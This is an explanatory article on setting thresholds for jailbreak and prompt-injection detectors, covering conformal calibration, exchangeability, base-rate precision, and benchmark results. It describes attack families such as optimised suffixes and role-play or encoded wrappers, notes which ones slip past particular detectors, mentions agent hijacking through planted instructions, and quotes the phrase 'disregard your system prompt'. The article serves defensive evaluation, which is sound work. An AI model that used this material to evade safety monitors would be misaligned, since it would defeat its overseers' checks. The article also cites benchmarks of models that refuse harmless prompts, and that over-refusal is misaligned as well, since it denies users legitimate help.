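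Training may also explain part of the agreement with the reference classifier. If that classifier is similar to the model that wrote the training assessments, self-assessment will have learned some of the same mistakes. Self-assessment and refusal may also fail together, because an attack that gets Claude to answer may also lead it to classify the conversation as harmless. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that since June self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed. In one case, according to Phoenix, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer.

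Self-assessment is much less effective at blocking attacks. When the developers used it to stop answers in real time, the attack success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see what had triggered a block and try again. A 1% false-positive rate would also be hard to accept for blocking, since the final Constitutional Classifiers system flags only about 0.05% of exchanges. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background, groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to its safety team.

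## How is the threshold set, and does the promised false-positive rate hold?

An operator who wants a false-positive rate of 1% has to set the threshold at the score that only 1% of benign prompts exceed. The operator estimates that score from a calibration set, a sample of prompts known to be benign. If future benign prompts resemble the sample closely enough, the false-positive rate provably holds on average. In two studies from 2026, the measured rates were often several times higher than intended.

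### The quantile rule

The usual threshold is a quantile of the calibration scores. With $C$ for the calibration set and $\alpha$ for the target rate, Tehabsim and colleagues write it as

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big),$$

where $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the value that a share $\alpha$ of the scores exceed. For 200 calibration prompts and a target of 1%, the threshold is the third-highest score, because two of the 200 prompts exceed it.

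That threshold is slightly too low. The 200 sorted scores create 201 gaps, including those above the highest score and below the lowest. A new benign prompt's score is equally likely to fall in any gap, and three gaps are above the third-highest score, so the false-positive rate on new prompts is 3/201 on average, or 1.5%. Using the second-highest score as the threshold lowers it to 2/201, just under 1%. The difference hardly matters with 10,000 calibration prompts.

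### Conformal p-values

Conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, includes this correction. For calibration scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the conformal p-value of a new prompt $x$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \geq s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

and the detector flags the prompt if $p(x) \leq \alpha$. If six of 999 calibration prompts score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 7/1,000, or 0.7%, and a detector with a 1% target flags it. This doesn't mean the prompt has a 0.7% chance of being benign. It means that at most 0.7% of benign prompts would get a p-value this low.

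The proof uses only ranks. Suppose the new prompt is benign and no two scores are equal. If the new prompt is interchangeable with the calibration prompts, its score is equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ possible ranks. The p-value is at most $\alpha$ only when the score is among the highest $\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$, so

$$P\big(p(x) \leq \alpha\big) = \frac{\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \leq \alpha.$$

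Ties can only increase the p-value, because the formula counts every calibration score that equals the new prompt's score. They make the test less likely to flag a prompt, so the guarantee still holds. *GridAnchor* (2026), which uses these p-values to check AI agents that manage energy systems, adds that without ties the false-positive rate is at least $\alpha - 1/(n+1)$, which is close to the allowed $\alpha$ when there are many calibration scores.

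The proof doesn't require a good score. A detector that gave every prompt a random number would also have a false-positive rate of at most 1%, and would catch about 1% of attacks. But the developer has to fix the score before calibration. If they tune the detector on the calibration prompts, those prompts are no longer interchangeable with new ones.

### What exchangeability requires

Statisticians call this interchangeability exchangeability. *WATCH* (2025), a method for monitoring AI systems in use, defines it as a joint distribution that stays the same under every reordering $\sigma$:

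$$F(z_1, \dots, z_{n+1}) = F(z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, z_{\sigma(n+1)}).$$

Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, but so do some dependent ones, such as cards from a shuffled deck.

An operator can make a fixed collection of prompts exchangeable by shuffling it. If they randomly split last month's benign traffic in half, a threshold set on one half will give the promised false-positive rate on the other, apart from chance variation. But the shuffle doesn't make next month's traffic exchangeable with last month's, so a study that calibrates and tests a detector on random halves of the same dataset gives little evidence about the false-positive rate in use.

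*WATCH* points out that a small p-value is evidence against exchangeability in general. An attack can cause one, but so can a new group of harmless users.

*DOMIC* (2026), a paper on detecting changes in how variables depend on each other, shows that no procedure can certify exchangeability from a single sequence of observations, because any sequence could have come from a random shuffle of its own values. Data can still reveal a violation of exchangeability.

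### How many benign prompts are enough?

With $n$ benign calibration prompts, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, which a prompt gets when it scores higher than all of them. With 200 calibration prompts, that is just under 0.5%, so a detector with a target false-positive rate of 0.1% would never flag anything. A target of 0.1% needs at least 999 calibration prompts, and one of 0.05% needs at least 1,999.

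More data also reduces the effect of an unlucky sample. As Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, emphasise, the conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, but an operator has only one. If scores don't tie, the actual false-positive rate for a particular calibration set follows a known distribution:

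$$\text{false-positive rate} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor.$$

For a target of 1%, the formula gives these figures.

| Calibration prompts | Smallest possible p-value | Standard deviation of the actual rate | Chance that the actual rate exceeds 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.50% | 0.70 points | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.31 points | 7% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.10 points | under 0.01% |

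An unlucky calibration set can push the false-positive rate above the target, and the rate stays there until the operator replaces the set. Bates and colleagues therefore construct larger p-values that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, are valid for the operator's own calibration set at every threshold. The correction raises the smallest possible p-value more when the calibration set is small. With 1,000 calibration prompts, the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.1% to about 0.46%. With 200, it is about 2.3%, so the detector cannot flag any prompt at a 1% target.

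Checking a low false-positive rate takes more data than setting the threshold. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false alarm in $n$ independent benign prompts is $(1-f)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05%, the operator needs

$$(1 - 0.0005)^n \leq 0.05,$$

which gives about 6,000 benign prompts without a single false alarm. If one false alarm occurs, the number rises to about 9,500.

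Even a detector that meets the target can easily fail this check. If its true false-positive rate is 0.04%, it has only a 9% chance of processing 6,000 prompts without a false alarm. At a rate of 0.01%, the chance is 55%. By the same arithmetic, zero false alarms on 500 benign prompts shows only that the rate is below about 0.6%.

### Scores with only a few values

Some detectors can't reach the target rate without missing many attacks, because their scores take too few values. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied this in malicious-email detection, using a fine-tuned BERT classifier and two general-purpose models that they asked for the probability that an email was phishing. They set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate in two ways, first on validation data, as is usual, and then by conformal calibration on 2,000 legitimate emails. Each of the last two columns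 gives the false-positive rate, then the detection rate.

| Scorer | Distinct scores | Usual threshold | Conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8%; 99.6% | 0.6%; 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0%; 93.8% | 0.8%; 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5%; 88.7% | 0.1%; 56.4% |

A score with ten possible values allows only about ten thresholds. For GPT-4o, one threshold gave a false-positive rate of 1.5% and the next one up gave 0.1%. Conformal calibration selected the higher threshold and lost a third of the detections. The usual method exceeded the promised false-positive rate with both general-purpose models, probably because it flagged every email tied at the threshold. Rescaling the scores didn't help because it can't separate emails with the same score.

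Finer scores helped more. Bista and colleagues let GPT-4o answer with some randomness. Averaging three answers per email instead of using one raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105 and detection from 28.5% to 73.2%, with a false-positive rate of about 0.5% in both cases. Breaking ties at random also raised detection, but then 17.2% of the decisions depended on a random number. A jailbreak detector that asks a model to print a grade has the same problem with coarse scores, which is an argument for using the probabilities of all possible grades, as SelfGrader does.

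### Curated prompts and real users

The exchangeability assumption fails badly when the calibration prompts are tidier than users' prompts. In November 2026, Tehabsim and colleagues measured the effect on four detectors that use the protected model's internals: MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe. They included windowed perplexity for comparison. The protected models were Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, all open and with seven or eight billion parameters.

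The attacks came from twelve families, and none was adapted to the detectors. Two families, SAA and nanoGCG, append optimised suffixes. Another translates requests into Zulu, and DrAttack splits them into parts. The others are AutoDAN, PAIR, the similar TAP, three versions of PAP, jailbreaks collected from the internet, and the prompts from the JailJudge benchmark.

The team used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, to set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate. MTK's false-positive rate on Llama-2 was close to 5% for other Dolly prompts, as expected from the rank argument. The team then applied the same thresholds to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had written to a chatbot.

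| False-positive rate on ToxicChat (target 5%) | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK flagged between 2.3 and 5.4 times as many benign prompts as intended. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, the false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

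The small calibration sample of 200 prompts does not fully explain the deviation. The team calculated that chance alone would keep the measured rate below about 9% in 95% of cases, and most combinations exceeded that. MTK also had a lower false-positive rate when the team calibrated it on equally small samples of ToxicChat. Obvious attacks among the real users' prompts do not explain the deviation either, since removing WildChat prompts with explicit jailbreak markers changed little.

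Dolly prompts get lower scores than real users' prompts. For MTK and the linear probe, this is probably partly because 300 of their 800 benign reference examples also come from Dolly, though the team removed exact duplicates from the calibration set. Windowed perplexity has no reference examples and still flagged at least 12.2% of ToxicChat, so this overlap can't be the whole explanation. Curated instructions also seem to be more predictable than real users' prompts.

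### What a correct threshold does to detection

Tehabsim and colleagues then set the thresholds on about 1,000 benign ToxicChat prompts. MTK's false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the detectors missed many more attacks. The figures below are average detection rates over the twelve families on Llama-2.

| Detector | Dolly threshold, 5% target | ToxicChat threshold, 5% target | ToxicChat threshold, 1% target | Mean AUROC |
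|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 96.5% | 57.0% | 12.5% | 0.935 |
| Linear probe | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% | 0.950 |
| GradSafe | 77.5% | 69.7% | 22.0% | 0.937 |
| HiddenDetect | 62.0% | 48.8% | 7.9% | 0.893 |
| Windowed perplexity | 34.3% | 25.2% | 17.1% | 0.574 |

The scores were the same in every column, so only the threshold differed. MTK's 96.5% detection rate came with a false-positive rate of nearly 24% on real users' prompts. Reporting that detection rate next to the nominal 5% false-positive rate combines two different operating points.

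At the 1% target, the highest average detection rate for any of the four internal detectors on any model was 41.6%, from the linear probe on Llama-3. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest mean AUROC of any detector-model combination, 0.962, but caught only 17.4% of attacks.

The averages also hide large differences between attack families. At the 5% target on Llama-3, MTK detected only 0.2% of SAA prompts (one in 500), although its AUROC for them was 0.918. On Mistral, it detected every SAA prompt but only 10.8% of AutoDAN prompts and 12.4% of DrAttack prompts, although its AUROC was about 0.93 for both. Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, 11 had at least one sizeable attack family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20%.

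The published SAA prompts all contain the same underlying request, so the team checked whether that request caused the low detection rate. They put 850 different requests into the same template. MTK caught 0.7% of them on Llama-3 and 11.2% on Llama-2, much as before. Without the suffixes, it caught 96.9% and 93.5%. The suffix therefore seems to keep MTK from detecting the attack.

The suffix stands out when measured by perplexity. At the 1% false-positive target, windowed perplexity caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, while no internal detector caught more than 10% on any model. Running both kinds of detector would help against such attacks, but their combined false positives would have to stay within the target.

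All these rates count attack prompts, whether or not the attack worked. The team manually checked 40 responses that HarmBench's judge had labelled harmful, and only three contained help that someone could act on.

### Reference examples are part of the detector

MTK stores 800 benign and 800 malicious examples. Tehabsim and colleagues redrew these examples at random and kept the test prompts fixed. On Mistral, the detection rate for SAA ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the draw, while the AUROC averaged over all families stayed fairly stable.

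The released version of MTK uses one random seed for each model. Compared with about 50 other runs, those seeds gave the best mean AUROC on three models and the second-best on the fourth. An operator who draws their own examples should expect somewhat worse results.

The team also tested whether including examples of an attack would close the gap. They replaced 200 of the 800 malicious examples with prompts in the style of SAA. In a control experiment, they replaced 200 with ordinary malicious prompts instead. After each change, they recalibrated the threshold to target a 5% false-positive rate. Each cell gives the detection rate for SAA, then the mean rate for the other eleven families, both averaged over three sets of examples.

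| Malicious examples replaced | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0%; 61.0% | 0.2%; 78.5% | 43.8%; 47.2% | 1.1%; 56.3% |
| 200, with ordinary ones | 0.0%; 55.5% | 0.2%; 78.9% | 35.7%; 41.7% | 0.9%; 55.9% |
| 200, with SAA-style ones | 70.6%; 56.4% | 100%; 72.7% | 32.4%; 9.5% | 100%; 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the new examples raised detection of SAA from about 1% or less to 100%, but lowered detection of the other families by six or seven percentage points. On Llama-2, detection of the other families fell about as much in the control experiment as it did with the SAA examples, so those examples probably didn't cause the drop. On Mistral, the change made every result worse and reduced detection of the other families to 9.5%.

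The Mistral result is less strange given how MTK works. MTK gives high scores to prompts whose pattern of neighbours differs from that of benign prompts, so an attack can score high without resembling the malicious examples. New examples change the pattern for benign prompts too, and the effect on any one attack family is hard to predict. An operator who adds examples of a recent attack needs to recalibrate the threshold and then retest all the other families.

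### Calibrating on real traffic

Thresholds can transfer well between collections of real conversations. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two Constitutional Classifiers systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, and both refused less than 0.1% of Anthropic's production traffic. The classifiers target a narrow subject, weapons capable of mass harm, which probably makes them less sensitive to differences in how people write.

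Real traffic creates another problem because it contains unlabelled attacks. Suppose 10 of 1,000 calibration prompts are unlabelled attacks that score above all the benign ones. For a 1% target, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, which belongs to one of those attacks. The detector will flag almost no benign prompts and miss every attack that scores lower than those ten.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds in experiments that contamination of the calibration set usually pushes the false-positive rate well below the target and reduces detection. If the hidden attacks score lower than benign prompts, as the SAA attacks did under HiddenDetect on Llama-3, the threshold is instead too low and false alarms increase. Removing suspicious prompts from the calibration set by hand can also make the threshold too low, because a person may remove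 harmless prompts that merely look alarming.

### Can a prompt's paraphrases calibrate the detector?

At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Punjabi, in *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, proposed a way to calibrate without a sample of traffic. The null hypothesis is that a benign prompt is exchangeable with harmless paraphrases of it. If $x$ has $m$ paraphrases $x'_1, \dots, x'_m$, the rank argument gives a p-value for that prompt alone:

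$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{j : s(x'_j) \geq s(x)\}}{m+1}.$$

Punjabi audited five guard models: Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. The benign prompts were 150 items from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. At their default thresholds, the guard models flagged between 5% and 92% of the harmless paraphrases. These prompts are unusually difficult, so the rates for ordinary traffic should be much lower.

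The proposed correction, Paraphrase-Conformal Calibration, sets a separate threshold for each prompt. It brought the false-positive rate to between 11% and 23%, reducing it by a factor of up to 7.7. But it must have raised the rate for the guard model that started lowest, at 5%, since no corrected rate was below 11%.

The correction also removed most of the guard models' ability to detect attacks. On the benchmark JailbreakBench, they caught 36% to 100% of attacks before the correction. Afterwards, Llama Guard 4 caught 42% and the other four caught 10% to 14%. Those four rates are no better than the false-positive rates on the difficult benign prompts, so for these models the corrected test is close to guessing.

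### Are paraphrases exchangeable?

A prompt and its paraphrases are exchangeable only if their order carries no information, so that nobody could pick out the original better than chance. This is doubtful when a person wrote the prompt and a language model paraphrased it, because the model is likely to tidy the grammar and change the tone.

The choice of benchmark makes the problem worse. XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard contain prompts chosen because their wording makes models refuse. For example, a question about how to "kill" a computer process fits these benchmarks, but a paraphrase that says "stop" might not. The originals should therefore score higher than their paraphrases more often than chance would predict, which raises the false-positive rate above the target.

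If the prompts and paraphrases were exchangeable, Punjabi's p-values would be spread evenly over their possible values, whatever the quality of the guard model. Their Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from an even spread, which is the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative distributions, was between 0.13 and 0.28, with every confidence interval above zero. Because the rank argument holds for any fixed score, the uneven p-values are, apart from ties, further evidence against the exchangeability assumption, although Punjabi presents them as a finding about the guard models.

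The number of paraphrases also limits how low the false-positive rate can be set. With nine paraphrases, for example, the smallest possible p-value is 10%, so a test with a threshold below 10% would flag nothing. Punjabi calls the region around 10% a "structural floor". If the target was near 10%, sampling error with 150 prompts could explain a measured rate of 11% or even 14%, but it could hardly explain 23%. This suggests that both the small number of paraphrases and the failure of exchangeability kept the rates high.

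More paraphrases would lower the floor, but detection would still suffer because paraphrases of a harmful request are usually harmful too, and a good guard model also gives them high scores. If attacks are as exchangeable with their paraphrases as benign prompts are, the detection rate equals the false-positive rate, no matter how good the guard model is. The test can work only if rewording changes the scores of attacks but not those of benign prompts. This is plausible for attacks that use a gibberish suffix, but much less so for requests that are harmful in any wording.

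### What a conformal guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed attacks. On Llama-3, MTK had a false-positive rate of 3.2%, within the 5% limit, but missed 499 of 500 SAA prompts. An operator who needs a minimum detection rate has to measure detection separately for each attack family, and reject the detector if no threshold meets both the false-positive and detection requirements.

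The guarantee also covers only the average over all benign prompts, so a small group can still have a high false-positive rate. Mondrian calibration, which calibrates each group separately, solves this for groups that the operator can identify from the input. *GridAnchor* does this for six types of claim by an AI agent. For prompts, the groups could be languages or subjects. Each group needs its own calibration set, so 50 groups with a 0.1% target would require at least 49,950 benign prompts. The method can't protect a group that the operator hasn't defined, and within each group the guarantee still covers only the average.

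A change in traffic weakens the guarantee by a known amount at most. If the total variation distance between the old and new benign distributions is $\varepsilon$, Bista and colleagues note that

$$P\big(p(x) \leq \alpha\big) \leq \alpha + \varepsilon.$$

When the target is low, even a small distance between the distributions allows a false-positive rate several times the target. With a 1% target and a distance of 0.05, the rate could be as high as 6%. MTK's false-positive rate on Mistral was about 22 percentage points above the target, so by the same bound the Dolly and ToxicChat distributions must be at least roughly 0.22 apart. The shift was milder in the email experiments, where a BERT threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on one source of legitimate email gave 2.1% on another.

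An operator who knows how traffic has changed can reweight the calibration prompts to match. Suppose programming questions have gone from 20% to 40% of benign traffic and nothing else has changed. Each programming question in the calibration set then counts twice, and every other prompt counts 0.75 times. *Watermarking* (2026), a paper on proving that text came from an AI model, notes that such weighting restores validity only if the operator knows the ratio between the new and old distributions or can estimate it well. Estimating this ratio for whole prompts is nearly as hard as estimating the distributions. Weighting also can't help with kinds of prompts missing from the calibration set.

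The remaining option is to recalibrate on recent benign prompts. A detector that reads activations needs this after every update to the protected model, even if the users haven't changed, because the update changes the scores. *Watermarking* treats each recalibration as a new version of the detector. This makes sense for jailbreak detection too, because a new threshold changes the detection rate for every attack family as well as the false-alarm rate.

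## When attacks are rare, how many alarms are false, and which harmless prompts cause them?

A detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are real attacks, depends on both its error rates and how common attacks are.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose an assistant receives a million prompts and one in a thousand is an attack. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1% flags 900 of the 1,000 attacks and 9,990 of the 999,000 benign prompts. Only 900 of its 10,890 alarms are real, a precision of about 8%. A false-positive rate of 0.05%, roughly the share of production traffic that Anthropic's final classifier system flags, would reduce the false alarms to about 500 and raise the precision to 64%.

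Bayes' rule gives the general formula. With $\rho$ for the share of attacks in traffic, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-positive rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\rho\, d}{\rho\, d + (1-\rho)\, f}.$$

The table gives the precision of a detector that catches 90% of attacks.

| Attacks in traffic | 5% false positives | 1% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 91% | 99% | 99.5% |
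| 1 in 100 | 15% | 48% | 90% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 8.3% | 47% | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 15% |

The formula is easier to reason about when written as odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \frac{d}{f}.$$

An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by $d/f$, the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. For the detector with a 1% false-positive rate, $d/f$ is 90. That is strong evidence, but the odds before the alarm are 1 to 999, so only 8.3% of alarms are real. Catching every attack instead of 90% of them would raise this precision only to 9.1%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 15%. With detection still at 90%, the false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.09% for at least half the alarms to be real.

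A stricter threshold usually improves precision but misses more attacks. The detector with the two bell curves catches 14% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With one attack per thousand prompts, its precision at that threshold is 12%, so 88% of its alarms are false.

Accuracy, the share of all prompts classified correctly, does not reveal the problem. A program that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate on this traffic, compared with 99.0% for the detector with a 1% false-positive rate.

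### The argument from intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before chat assistants existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson considered software that searches a computer system's logs for break-ins. He imagined a small installation that each day writes a million log records and has two attempted intrusions. Each attempt affects about ten records, so only about 20 records in a million are evidence of an intrusion.

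Even if the software caught all 20, it would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught 70% of them at that rate, 58% of its alarms would be real. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, more than missed intrusions, limit how useful such a system can be. In his example, the absence of an alarm is reassuring mainly because nearly everything in the logs is harmless.

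Axelsson also expected the security officer to learn to ignore alarms if most were false, even if there were few enough to investigate. He mentions security lore that the best time to get past an electronic alarm is during the day, when the guards are used to false alarms. His frequencies were assumptions, and he called for measurements to replace them.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, estimated that a network receiving 2.5 terabytes a day would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift to check its false alarms. The estimate assumes false alarms on 0.37% of packets and analysts who each check 12 alarms an hour. The total is so large because it counts each packet as a separate case, and Erbacher acknowledges that whole sessions are less of a problem. Prompts are also far fewer than packets. If analysts worked at the same speed for eight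 hours a day, the 10,890 alarms in the first example would occupy 113 of them for a day, and the 1,400 alarms at the lower false-positive rate would occupy 15.

Published figures can also mislead because researchers define "false alarm rate" differently. Erbacher found papers that divide false alarms by all benign events and another that divides them by all alarms. In the first example, those two definitions give 1% and 92%.

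### Estimating how rare attacks are

An operator can't read the base rate off the traffic, because most prompts have no labels. But the share of traffic that a detector flags, $F$, equals $\rho d + (1-\rho) f$, and solving for the base rate gives

$$\rho = \frac{F - f}{d - f}.$$

In the first example, the detector flags 1.089% of prompts, and the formula correctly returns one attack per thousand.

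The estimate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If that rate is actually 1.05% but the operator believes it is 1%, the formula gives a base rate of 0.16%, which is more than 50% too high. When attacks are rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so a small percentage error in the expected number of false alarms can be as large as the number of attacks. Labelling a random sample of flagged prompts by hand is usually a better way to find the precision, but it gives no information about the attacks the detector missed.

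### Measurements from related detectors

Two 2026 studies calculate precision at realistic base rates for detectors built for related tasks. One covers prompt injection, text that tries to override an application's instructions. Injections are often worded like jailbreaks, but some aren't jailbreaks because they don't ask for anything forbidden.

Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven prompt-injection detectors in *PIDS-Bench*. The best of those they trained, a fine-tuned version of the small language model DeBERTa, had an F1 score of 0.988 on a test set in which 53% of the prompts were injections. It flagged 1.2% of the benign prompts. They then used its error rates, and those of the smaller DistilBERT, to calculate how precision would change as injections became rarer.

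| Benign prompts per injection | DeBERTa precision | DistilBERT precision |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 89.3% | 81.3% |
| 99 | 43.1% | 28.4% |
| 999 | 7.0% | 3.8% |

F1 includes precision, so it falls too. At one injection per 999 benign prompts, the DeBERTa detector's F1 would be about 0.13. The 7.0% precision may also be too high, because a language model paraphrased all the benign prompts, and text from real users could cause more false alarms.

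The other study concerns agents, language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email or payment services. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven earlier evaluations and reports that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied that share.

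They then tested their own detectors at an assumed attack rate of 2%. A logistic regression based on the agent's tool calls had an AUROC of 0.879, but its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one. Precision was this low partly because they set the threshold to catch 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data, which produced a false-positive rate of 19%.

The detector's precision depended as much on the harmless cases in the test set as on the attack rate. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of harmless sessions designed to be difficult. Its precision would have been 11.7% if all the harmless sessions had been ordinary, and 3.9% if all had been difficult. A published precision therefore means little without a description of the harmless inputs.

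Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a released prompt that has a language model judge whether an agent is pursuing a goal its user didn't set. On recorded runs from another benchmark, it flagged 90.0% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones with the open model Llama 3.3 as the judge. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% and 3.8%. At a 2% attack rate, switching from Llama to Claude raises the precision from 9.6% to 32%.

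### Alarming words and instruction-like phrasing

A small group of harmless prompts can cause most of the false alarms. In the earlier example, security questions made up 2% of harmless prompts but caused about 60% of the false alarms.

XSTest and OR-Bench, the collections used in Punjabi's audit, show what kinds of harmless prompts cause false alarms. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts in ten categories, along with 200 harmful prompts for contrast. Some of the harmless prompts use a violent word in an innocent sense or a figure of speech. Others ask about historical atrocities or the private lives of fictional characters. OR-Bench has about 80,000 prompts written by language models, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that strong models often refused. Researchers built both collections to study models that refuse too much, but the guard models in the audit made similar mistakes.

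Shire and Kim made a similar collection for prompt injection. It contains 600 harmless prompts written for the purpose and 872 from public datasets, selected because they mention subjects such as security, instructions or system prompts (the text an operator uses to configure an assistant). The DeBERTa detector flagged 48% of the written prompts and 31% of the public ones. If an application's harmless prompts all resembled the public ones, and it received one injection for every 999 of them, about 0.3% of the detector's alarms would be correct.

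Single words can cause false alarms in a simpler detector, a logistic regression on words and word pairs. Its coefficient for "disregard" is 5.18, so if the word has a weight of 0.3 in a prompt, it adds about 1.55 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of an injection by 4.7. "Tool", "internal", "system" and "hidden" also have large coefficients. The detector was run on prompts from two users who were trying to prevent attacks. One asked why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky, which scored 0.72, and the other asked for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking, which scored 0.85.

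A list of fixed keywords and patterns did worse, matching only 3.5% of the injections in the main test set but 22.9% of the harmless prompts in the difficult collection. Harmless prompts that discuss attacks apparently contain these keywords and patterns more often than actual attacks do.

Phrasing matters as well as vocabulary. Among the public prompts, the DeBERTa detector flagged 59% of those with phrases such as "act as" or "imagine you are", and 25% of the rest. The source of the prompts had a separate, smaller effect. The detector flagged 37% of those from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations, and 5% of those from Dolly, a curated collection. Part of that difference may come from the training data, which included paraphrases of other Dolly prompts but no harmless prompts from LMSYS.

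Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the detector gave about a third of the difficult harmless prompts scores above 0.9. Shire and Kim tried every threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or more, and the lowest average false-positive rate on the public prompts was 22.6%.

They also retrained the detector with 419 extra harmless examples full of security language. Its false-positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on the specially written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts, so testing on the written prompts alone would have hidden the remaining false alarms. The extra examples resembled the written prompts, and the detector seems to have learned that particular style of harmless text. Adding harmless examples from real conversations might work better, but they didn't test this.

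### Harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers

BELLS-O, by Waibl and colleagues, is the largest recent comparison of jailbreak detectors on harmless prompts. It covers 33 systems from 17 developers, but ran the jailbreak tests on only 19 of them. Five of the 19 were dedicated detectors, trained to recognise jailbreaks or prompt injections. The other 14 were general-purpose language models, instructed to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one.

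BELLS-O labels a prompt by its request and ignores the wrapper, so it could apply the same transformations to harmful and harmless requests. One set contains 6,406 prompts made from 720 requests with 13 techniques. Another set, BET, contains 9,069 prompts that combine techniques from a library of 148. WildJailbreak supplied 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, and a collection of jailbreaks from the internet supplied 1,364 more attacks. The figures below are averages over these datasets for the five dedicated detectors and a selection of the general models.

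| System | Kind | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Dedicated | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| PIGuard | Dedicated | 72.7% | 58.5% |
| LLM Guard | Dedicated | 63.4% | 50.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | Dedicated | 52.2% | 31.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | Dedicated | 43.7% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 86.4% | 12.5% |
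| GPT-5 mini | General | 81.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | General | 68.2% | 6.1% |

Every dedicated detector flagged more than 25% of the harmless prompts. The two versions of Prompt Guard 2 exceed 25% only because of BET, whose 836 harmless prompts are all versions of one sentence. Without BET, they would average about 21% and 14%. The other three detectors exceed 25% on every dataset.

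Results for single techniques explain the high rates. The next table covers the set made from 720 requests. Each cell gives the median false-positive rate, then the median detection rate.

| Wrapper | Dedicated detectors | General models |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded text | 43.0%; 54.7% | 2.1%; 91.4% |
| Rare language | 8.1%; 16.6% | 0%; 80.2% |
| Data format such as JSON | 82.0%; 89.4% | 43.5%; 96.2% |
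| Letters drawn with symbols | 44.0%; 43.1% | 0.5%; 10.1% |
| Role-play, authority or fiction | 70.0%; 70.5% | 16.8%; 85.9% |
| Nonsense suffix | 4.0%; 10.3% | 0%; 90.8% |
| Request placed among harmless questions | 5.0%; 6.5% | 1.0%; 89.4% |

For most wrappers, the dedicated detectors flagged harmful and harmless requests at similar rates. They responded to the wrapper and hardly at all to the request inside it. The clearest case is PIGuard, which flagged 53.5% of the harmful prompts and 52.3% of the harmless ones over the whole set.

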